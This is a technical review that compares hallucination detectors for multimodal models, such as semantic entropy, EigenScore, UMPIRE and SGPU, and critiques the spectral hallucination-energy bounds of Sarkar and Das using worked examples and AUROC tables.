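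Some detectors use scores that change gradually as the answers become less alike. Kernel language entropy builds a diffusion kernel from a graph of the answers' similarities and measures how evenly the kernel's eigenvalues are spread. For three answers at a diffusion time of 1, with each pair's similarity set to 0 or 1, the entropy is about 0.4 if all three agree, 0.9 if two agree and 1.1 if none do. EigenScore instead takes the covariance matrix of the answers' hidden states and adds up the logarithms of its eigenvalues.

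### Semantic volume

The sum of the logarithms of a matrix's eigenvalues is the logarithm of its determinant. If each answer is a vector of length 1, the determinant of the similarity matrix is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. *Semantic Volume* (2025) explains that two answers at an angle $\theta$ have a volume of $\sin\theta$. This is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. In the example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the three answers have a volume of 0.43. Replacing "blanket" with another synonym that has a similarity of 0.9 to both other answers would reduce the volume to 0.17.

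Two identical answers make the volume zero, however different the others are. Methods avoid taking the logarithm of zero by adding a small constant to each eigenvalue, but this gives a single odd answer a lot of influence. For example, with ten answers, a constant of 0.001, and similarities of 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, changing one of ten identical answers raises the log-determinant by 6.8. Moving from there to a five-to-five split raises it by only another 1.0, although an even split is surely a much stronger sign of uncertainty.

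Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combine volume with the probabilities of the answers. For $k$ answers with embeddings in the rows of $\Phi$, their score is

$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $i$, $\epsilon$ is the small constant, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The sum in the second term estimates the chance that two random answers differ in wording. If the model answers "sofa" 60% of the time, "couch" 30% and "blanket" 10%, that chance is 54%. Much of this comes from the two synonyms, which add little to the volume term because their vectors are close.

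Lau and colleagues tested the score on questions about images, speech and video, with a different multimodal model for each. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Score | VQAv2 (images) | OKVQA (images) | Spoken SQuAD (speech) | VidMME (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.770 | 0.695 | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.731 |
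| EigenScore | 0.853 | 0.736 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| UMPIRE | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.812 | 0.812 |

UMPIRE leads in every column, but on speech its lead over semantic entropy is negligible. The audio tests cover only spoken language, so they don't show whether the score would detect an invented nonspeech sound, such as a dog bark. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable and get higher UMPIRE scores. *The Illusion of Progress* found that EigenScore correlates strongly with answer length, so UMPIRE also needs to be compared with a length baseline, although length can distort the scores less on VQAv2, where answers are short.

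Lau and colleagues also recomputed the scores after removing the image but keeping the same answers. EigenScore's AUROC barely changed, and they conclude that it measures variation among the answers without taking the image into account. This conclusion is only partly justified, because the image had already influenced how much the answers varied when the model generated them. UMPIRE's AUROC fell, as expected, because its score includes the probability of each answer given the input.

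Hoche and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to UMPIRE. They tested four models on four sets of image questions and two image classification tasks, without VQAv2. Their own method, SGPU, uses a separate sentence encoder to compare the answers and feeds the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix to a trained classifier. It doesn't need the model's hidden states or probabilities. These are mean AUROCs over the datasets:

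| Method | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mean of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.780 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| EigenScore, covariance | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.716 |
| EigenScore, cosine similarity | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.746 |
| UMPIRE | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| SAPLMA (trained, one answer) | 0.787 | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| SGPU, trained per model and dataset | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
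| SGPU, trained on pooled data | 0.799 | 0.755 | 0.766 |

UMPIRE does worse than semantic entropy here for all four models, although three of the question datasets also appear in Lau and colleagues' tests. Each paper's method comes first in its own comparison, so neither ranking is very convincing. When SGPU trains on data pooled from several models and datasets, its average score is almost the same as that of kernel language entropy, which needs no training. Most of SGPU's advantage therefore seems to come from fitting the particular model and dataset.

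### Repeated wrong answers

Suppose a photograph shows a red banana and the model answers "yellow" ten times. The similarity matrix has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine zeros, as it would if the model had answered "red" ten times. No score that uses only these eigenvalues, even a trained one, can distinguish the two cases. UMPIRE's probability term doesn't help if the model is confident that the banana is yellow. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and aim only to detect confabulations, in which the model lacks the relevant knowledge and gives arbitrary answers that vary.

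This is a serious limitation for multimodal models because many of their errors are consistent. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question, so asking again would seldom have exposed a wrong "yes". In captions, most of the hallucinated mentions that Zheng and colleagues counted were of objects that recurred under different prompts, so a detector that treats repetition as a sign of truth would miss many of them.

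Hoche and colleagues report some success in detecting repeated errors. They examined 4,058 sets of answers in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer at least ten times on CIFAR-10, an image classification dataset. SGPU assigned low confidence to 304 sets that were wrong. It must have relied on other answers in the set or differences in wording, because sets of completely identical answers all have the same spectrum. The usefulness of these warnings also depends on how many correct sets received low confidence.

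### The cost of asking again

Sampling takes most of the time, because the model has to write every extra answer. On VQAv2, Lau and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.63 for the best single-pass method. UMPIRE reached 0.85 with two answers, which added about 0.3 seconds per question, and 0.87 with five. Computing its score took under a millisecond once the answers were available.

Other methods also take time to compare the answers. Lau and colleagues measured about 9 seconds per question for semantic entropy, while Hoche and colleagues measured 0.72 seconds for it on OKVQA. Hoche and colleagues also measured 0.66 seconds for SGPU and 2.01 seconds for kernel language entropy. The large gap between the two semantic entropy measurements suggests that running time depends heavily on software and hardware.

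Sampling is not always needed to improve on the single-pass figure of 0.63. In Hoche and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the hidden states from one answer, had a mean AUROC of 0.761, about the same as the best untrained sampling method. Sampling is therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples for training a classifier. It suits short answers better than captions. Ten 100-word descriptions take about ten times as long to generate as one, and a single uncertainty score for the set doesn't show which object the model invented.

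## The multimodal hallucination energy and its spectral bounds

The framework of Sarkar and Das gives each output an energy, places the outputs on a graph, and uses the graph's eigenvalues to set lower and upper limits on a "hallucination energy". These limits would be valuable if they held, since detectors such as LapEigvals and EigenScore come with no guarantees.

### Energy as distance from the prompt

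Sarkar and Das treat an output $x$ as having a text part, an image part and an audio part. For each modality $M$, one map turns that part of the output into a vector $\Phi_M(x)$ and another turns the prompt $p$ into a vector $\Psi_M(p)$. The difference between the two vectors is $r_M$. With $m$ modalities, the energy is

$$\mathcal{E}(x,p) = \sum_M \langle r_M, A_M r_M\rangle + \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{M \ne M'} \langle A_M^{1/2} r_M,\, R_{MM'} A_{M'}^{1/2} r_{M'}\rangle + \Big\lVert \bigotimes_M \Phi_M(x) - \bigotimes_M \Psi_M(p)\Big\rVert^2$$

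The first sum measures how far the output is from the prompt within each modality, and $A_M$ sets how much each direction counts. The second sum compares these differences between two modalities, using an operator $R_{MM'}$ that maps vectors from one space to the other without lengthening them. The last term combines the vectors from all the modalities into one long vector for the output and one for the prompt, and takes the squared distance between the two.

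Suppose only text and images are involved, each difference is the single number 1, and $A_M$ is 1. The first sum is then 2. If each pair of modalities counts once, the second sum adds 2 when $R$ is 1 and subtracts 2 when $R$ is −1. When $R$ is −1, the two sums cancel and leave only the joint term, even though the text and the image both depart from the prompt.

The printed formula counts each pair twice, as text-image and again as image-text, which would bring the first two sums to −2. Sarkar and Das prove that these sums can't be negative together, but their proof counts each pair once, a discrepancy that is easy to fix.

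A bigger problem is that the energy measures distance from the prompt, and a good answer needn't resemble its prompt. If the same text encoder processes both, a caption that repeated "Describe this picture" would have zero text energy. A caption also has no image or audio part, so the researcher has to supply one. The input photograph is the natural choice, but then the image term is the same for every caption of that photograph, true or false.

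### From energy to probability

Sarkar and Das then assume that the model's output probabilities have the Boltzmann form, which physicists use for systems in thermal equilibrium:

$$f_p(x) = \frac{\exp(-\mathcal{E}(x,p)/\mathcal{T})}{Z}$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with lower energy are more probable. This is the softmax formula with minus the energy in place of the score, so the scores of 3, 2 and 1 for "laptop", "dog" and "cushion" correspond to energies of −3, −2 and −1. Sarkar and Das justify the form by setting the energy equal to minus the logit.

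However, one can write any set of nonzero probabilities in this form by choosing suitable energies. The substantive claim is that the right energies are the embedding distances defined above, and there is no particular reason to expect a model's logits to match those distances.

The hallucination energy is the excess over a baseline $\mathcal{E}_\mathcal{K}$, such as a quantile of the energies of outputs in $\mathcal{K}$. It counts only for outputs outside $\mathcal{K}$:

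$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{hall}}(x,p) = \begin{cases}\max\big(\mathcal{E}(x,p) - \mathcal{E}_\mathcal{K},\, 0\big) & \text{if } x \notin \mathcal{K}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{K}\end{cases}$$

In the red banana example, let "red" be the only answer in $\mathcal{K}$ and the temperature be 1. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 20% and "red" 80%, the energy of "yellow" is higher by $\ln 4$, so its hallucination energy is about 1.4. If the model gives "yellow" 80% and "red" 20%, "yellow" has the lower energy and its hallucination energy is zero. The measure therefore gives no penalty when the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. These are the errors users are most likely to see, and repeated sampling also tends to miss them.

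### A graph built from distortion scores

The graph uses hyperedges, which can join more than two nodes at once, so a single hyperedge could link a word, an image patch and a stretch of sound. Its weight depends on the distortion scores of the nodes it joins. An output's distortion score compares the probability near that output with the probability near the closest member of the plausible set $\mathcal{K}$. For a hyperedge $e$, let $S$ be the sum of the differences between its nodes' distortion scores, taken pair by pair and ignoring signs, and let $H$ be the sum of the nodes' temperatures. The weight of the hyperedge is

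$$w(e) = e^{-\eta S/H}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The weight is 1 when all the scores are equal and falls toward zero as they spread apart.

For example, suppose a hyperedge joins the cat's image region, the word "cat" and the word "dog", with scores of 0, 0 and 2. Set $\eta$ and every temperature to 1. In the paper's main formula, $S$ counts each pair in both orders, which gives a weight of 0.07. In the paper's longer algorithm, $S$ counts each pair once, which gives 0.26. Adjusting $\eta$ can remove this difference.

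Changing $\eta$ can't easily remove the effect of hyperedge size, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, while the sum of temperatures grows only linearly. Large hyperedges therefore have much lower weights than small ones with the same mixture of scores. For example, if half the nodes on a hyperedge have a score of 0 and half have a score of 1, counting each pair once gives a weight of 0.61 for two nodes and 0.007 for twenty.

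The weights also depend only on how similar the scores are, not on what the nodes represent. If "dog" and "surfboard" are both absent from the photograph and both score 2, the edge between them has the maximum weight of 1. Apart from the choice of which nodes to join, the graph depends only on the distortion scores, so its eigenvalues can't be independent evidence that the scores are right.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Das describe a graph whose nodes are caption tokens and image patches, with edge weights computed from the similarity of fixed embeddings. This graph would be more informative, but their algorithm doesn't use it. It is also unclear what a distortion score would mean for an image patch, since the score applies to outputs.

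From the hyperedges, they build a normalized Laplacian for each kind of interaction. A hyperedge with $r$ nodes contributes $w(e)/r$ to the link between each pair of its nodes. The combined matrix is a weighted sum of these blocks:

$$L_{\text{multi}} = \sum_M \alpha_M L_M + \sum_{M,M'} \beta_{MM'} L_{MM'} + \gamma L_{\text{joint}}$$

For text, images and audio, there are three blocks for single modalities, three for pairs, and one for all three together. The coefficients can be any nonnegative numbers, and raising one increases the importance of that kind of interaction. Because the blocks are normalized, multiplying all the hyperedge weights in a block by the same number leaves the block unchanged. Doubling all the coefficients, however, doubles every eigenvalue of $L_{\text{multi}}$.

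### The two-sided bound

To compare an output with $\mathcal{K}$, Sarkar and Das define a contrast $c$. They put 1 at the output's node and subtract weights, adding up to 1, spread over the nodes in $\mathcal{K}$. They then scale each value by the square root of the node's degree and remove the component along the lowest eigenvector. Their main result is that, for every output outside $\mathcal{K}$,

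$$m\,e^{-2\tau\lambda_{\max}}\lVert c\rVert^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{hall}} \;\le\; M\,e^{-2\tau\lambda_2}\lVert c\rVert^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the diffusion time, and $m$ and $M$ are positive scale factors computed from the blocks.

The contrast doesn't always exist. Sarkar and Das require weights on $\mathcal{K}$ that make the weighted average degree of its nodes equal the degree of the output. In the three-node graph, "dog" has a degree of 0.6, while the image region and "cat" have degrees of 1.0 and 1.4. If those two make up $\mathcal{K}$, no average of their degrees can be as low as 0.6. This could happen often, because an output has weak links to the nodes in $\mathcal{K}$ when its distortion score is far from theirs.

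When the contrast does exist, the first step of the argument is sound. By the Courant-Fischer theorem, the diffusion form $c^\top e^{-2\tau L}c$ lies between $e^{-2\tau\lambda_{\max}}\lVert c\rVert^2$ and $e^{-2\tau\lambda_2}\lVert c\rVert^2$. For the three-node graph, with the simpler contrast "word minus image" and $\tau = 0.25$, the default in the paper's experiments, these bounds are 0.67 and 1.34. The diffusion form is 0.71 for "cat" and 1.29 for "dog". Both values are within the bounds, so the bounds don't help to tell the two words apart.

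The next step replaces the diffusion form with the hallucination energy, and this is where the argument fails. Sarkar and Das state that the excess energy is a sum of squares:

$$\mathcal{E}(x,p) - \mathcal{E}_\mathcal{K} = \sum_{i \ge 2} \zeta_i\, |\langle u_i, c\rangle|^2, \qquad \zeta_i \ge 0$$

They assert this without deriving it, and it can't be true in general. The left side compares two distances from the prompt, whereas the right side depends on the contrast between the output and $\mathcal{K}$. For example, if the prompt is at 0 on a line, a plausible output at 2 and a hallucinated output at 1, the energies are 4 for the plausible output and 1 for the hallucinated one, so the excess is −3. The right side can't equal −3 because it is a sum of squares with nonnegative coefficients.

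Negative excesses count as zero, so that output has zero hallucination energy. But the lower limit is above zero whenever the contrast isn't zero, so the bound is false for it. The sum of squares would mean that the model never gives an output outside $\mathcal{K}$ a higher probability than one at the baseline. Models regularly do, as when LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question about an absent object.

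Even if the sum of squares were right, the upper limit wouldn't follow. Sarkar and Das show only that each $\zeta_i$ is at most $M$, which gives an upper limit of $M\lVert c\rVert^2$. They derive the same limit for the full energy in an appendix. In the final result, they multiply this limit by $e^{-2\tau\lambda_2}$ without justifying the extra factor. In the three-node example with $M = 1$, the derivation gives a limit of 2, but the stated limit is 1.34.

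The lower limit requires each block to shrink the contrast no more than diffusion over the whole graph does. In a related passage, Sarkar and Das argue for this by saying that each block is "at least as contractive as the global diffusion", which means it shrinks the contrast at least as much. That would support an upper limit with a decay factor but undermine the lower limit.

Another argument in the appendix is mistaken. It bounds the full energy, applies the same limits to the baseline, and concludes that the difference between them "inherits" those limits. But the difference between two numbers that each lie between 1 and 3 can be anything from −2 to 2. A later formula in the same appendix avoids this mistake by subtracting the baseline from the lower limit and replacing any negative result with zero. This weaker limit would follow if the bound on the full energy held, but it often doesn't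 guarantee any hallucination energy. For example, if the lower limit on the full energy is 0.67 and the baseline is 1, the formula gives zero.

Sarkar and Das say the result shows that hallucination energy decays to zero as $\tau$ grows. The missing factor matters because an upper limit of $M\lVert c\rVert^2$ doesn't shrink as $\tau$ increases. In any case, $\tau$ is a setting of the measurement. Raising it from 0.25 to 1 lowers the diffusion form for "dog" from 1.29 to 0.37, but the caption still mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph.

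### The lower limit from Kalai and Vempala

Sarkar and Das use a theorem about text-only models to connect their energy with a known limit on hallucination. The theorem depends on the Good-Turing estimate, an old method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 15 of them belong to species that appear only once in her notes, the estimated chance that the next bird will be a species she hasn't recorded is about 15%.

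Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this to facts in training data. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from other facts. They also assume that the training data contain no errors. If $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents $n$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

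$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in the language it was trained on. There are at least $e^s$ plausible falsehoods for every fact, so $s$ measures how rare facts are by comparison.

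Suppose a million documents give an $\widehat{MF}$ of 40%, the miscalibration is 5%, and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. With $\delta$ at 1%, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.6%, so the model hallucinates at least 34% of the time when it generates statements of this kind. This happens because a calibrated model has to reserve some probability for facts missing from its training data, but it can't distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

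The theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing. Kalai and Vempala prove a version without the second condition, but its third term is multiplied by $n$. In the example, that term becomes 300, so the bound rules nothing out. *Innovation* (2026) also notes that this version becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

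Kalai and Vempala caution that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Training after the initial stage can reduce it, though the model becomes less calibrated, and they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts it has seen many times. They also find no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate about a source document it has been given, because a program could check the output against the source and discard mistakes. A photograph is a source in this sense, although checking a caption against it is harder than checking a summary against a document. Their theorem therefore sets no minimum rate at which a model must mention objects that aren't in the picture.

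Sarkar and Das apply the Good-Turing method to outputs sampled for the current prompt. They take the outputs outside $\mathcal{K}$ and count how often each occurs to estimate the chance of a hallucination that hasn't yet appeared in the sample. This estimate has little to do with facts that appear once in the training data.

The estimate can be very different from the hallucination rate. If the model describes the cat photograph 20 times and always writes "A dog sleeps on a sofa", no output appears exactly once, and the estimate is 0. If it writes 20 different false captions, the estimate is 1. The hallucination rate is 100% in both cases. Since long captions are rarely identical, the estimate for captioning would mostly reflect how much the wording varies.

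The method then multiplies the estimate by a constant $\xi$ between 0 and 1 to get a target $\vartheta$, and chooses $\tau$ so that the lower limit is at least as high:

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{2\lambda_{\max}}\ln\left(\frac{m\lVert c\rVert^2}{\vartheta}\right)$$

In the three-node graph with $m = 1$, a target of 0.2 requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.52, and a target of 0.7 requires it to be at most 0.24. Any target below $m\lVert c\rVert^2$ can be reached by reducing $\tau$, but this doesn't change the model's outputs or how often it hallucinates. The inequality also compares an energy with a probability, which have no common scale.

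The paper's longer algorithm also creates a practical conflict, because it never lets $\tau$ decrease over time. If $\tau$ were 0.5 when the target was 0.2, and the target later rose to 0.7, $\tau$ would have to fall, which the algorithm prevents.

### The energy table and surfaces

The experiments combine three datasets with three sets of models. Two of these sets use Whisper for audio and T5, a text model, with either CLIP or SigLIP as the image encoder. The third uses BLIP, a captioning model, with CLIP and Whisper. Sarkar and Das planned nine panels and left one blank because BLIP needs images and AudioCaps has only sound. The table gives the median energy in each of the others, with the lower and upper limits in brackets:

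| Dataset | CLIP, Whisper and T5 | BLIP, CLIP and Whisper | SigLIP, Whisper and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2.11 (0.42–3.05) | 1.98 (0.40–2.90) | 1.92 (0.38–2.85) |
| VQAv2 | 2.23 (0.50–3.28) | 2.05 (0.48–2.96) | 1.99 (0.45–2.90) |
| AudioCaps | 2.35 (0.55–3.50) | – | 2.08 (0.50–3.05) |

Every median lies between its limits, but this is no evidence for the bound. The energy surfaces in the paper, which show how energy varies with temperature and with a smoothing setting, plot the midpoint between the lower and upper limits:

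$$Z_{\text{mid}} = \frac{Z_{\text{lo}} + Z_{\text{hi}}}{2}$$

A midpoint always lies between the limits used to calculate it, so it can't test the bound. A test would require calculating the energy directly from its definition and counting how often it falls outside separately calculated limits. Sarkar and Das also report that the surfaces change with temperature as their theory predicts, but they calculate the surfaces from the theory's own limits, so this agreement doesn't test the theory either.

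Each upper limit is between 6.1 and 7.5 times its lower limit, although the paper calls the limits tight. The medians in the whole table differ by at most 0.43, while the closest pair of limits is 2.45 apart.

Sarkar and Das treat lower energy as better and highlight the SigLIP combination because it has the lowest median on every dataset. This comparison is unreliable because changing the encoder also changes the scale. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. If one encoder typically gives a matching image and text a cosine similarity of 0.3 and another gives them 0.1, the same correct caption has a squared distance of 1.4 with the first and 1.8 with the second. The scale factors $m$ and $M$ also differ from panel to panel.

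A rough correction is to divide each median by its upper limit:

| Dataset | CLIP, Whisper and T5 | BLIP, CLIP and Whisper | SigLIP, Whisper and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.674 |
| VQAv2 | 0.680 | 0.693 | 0.686 |
| AudioCaps | 0.671 | – | 0.682 |

SigLIP now has the lowest value only on COCO, and CLIP with Whisper and T5 has the lowest on the other two datasets. The differences are too small to justify preferring CLIP, but the result suggests that much of SigLIP's apparent advantage comes from the scale of the measurement.

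A better comparison would use hallucination rates judged by people or measured by CHAIR. If combinations with lower energy also hallucinated less on the same images, the energy would have some practical meaning. The paper reports no such comparison. It does give AUROCs, but for the distortion score alone, so they don't show whether the energy detects hallucinations. The data are also in some doubt because Sarkar and Das's program substitutes synthetic examples when part of a dataset is unavailable, and the energy table doesn't indicate whether this happened.

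### Later versions and possible uses

Sarkar and Das posted the first version of their paper in August 2025 and the fourth in December. The listing for the fourth names no journal or conference. The framework changed considerably between versions. In an early one, the term for a pair of modalities was based on the negative of the similarity between the output's own two vectors, and the experiments used two other datasets, Hallu-PI and GraphEval. As of October 2026, there is no obvious sign of a published reply, review or independent replication, although one could exist. The fourth version has a placeholder instead of a link to its code, which makes the experiments harder to repeat.

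Parts of the framework could still be useful without the bounds. The diffusion form ranked "cat" and "dog" correctly in the three-node graph, so researchers could calculate it for each output and test it as an ordinary detector. They would need to base the graph's weights on something other than the distortion scores and compare the result with simple baselines such as an object's position in the caption.

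Sarkar and Das's most distinctive idea is to trace an error to a modality. They suggest that separate energy terms could show whether a problem lies in the text, the image, the audio or the connection between them, and so what to fix. If a model invented a barking dog, for example, it would help to know whether the sound or the picture was responsible. But they don't report energies by modality, and the formula makes such figures hard to interpret. In the earlier example with text and images, setting $R$ to −0.5 gives contributions of 1 from the text, 1 from the image and −1 from the pair, leaving aside the joint term. The total is 1, so the text and the image would each account for 100% of the energy, and their interaction for −100%. The shares would also change with the coefficients.

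A more direct approach is to measure how much the model's output depends on each input. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use gradients to estimate the contribution of each visual and text token. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input. The method then suppresses misleading visual features and strengthens the image's influence relative to the text. They report fewer hallucinations on several benchmarks. Gradients give only a local approximation, and a large contribution from the image doesn't mean the model interpreted it correctly. But gradients describe the model that produced the answer, whereas an energy computed with CLIP or SigLIP may describe only the encoder.

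Researchers could test either approach on errors with a known cause. They could take videos that a model describes correctly, replace only the soundtracks, and keep the videos that the model then describes incorrectly. A good attribution method should assign those mistakes to the audio, and should assign mistakes to the picture when only the picture has changed.
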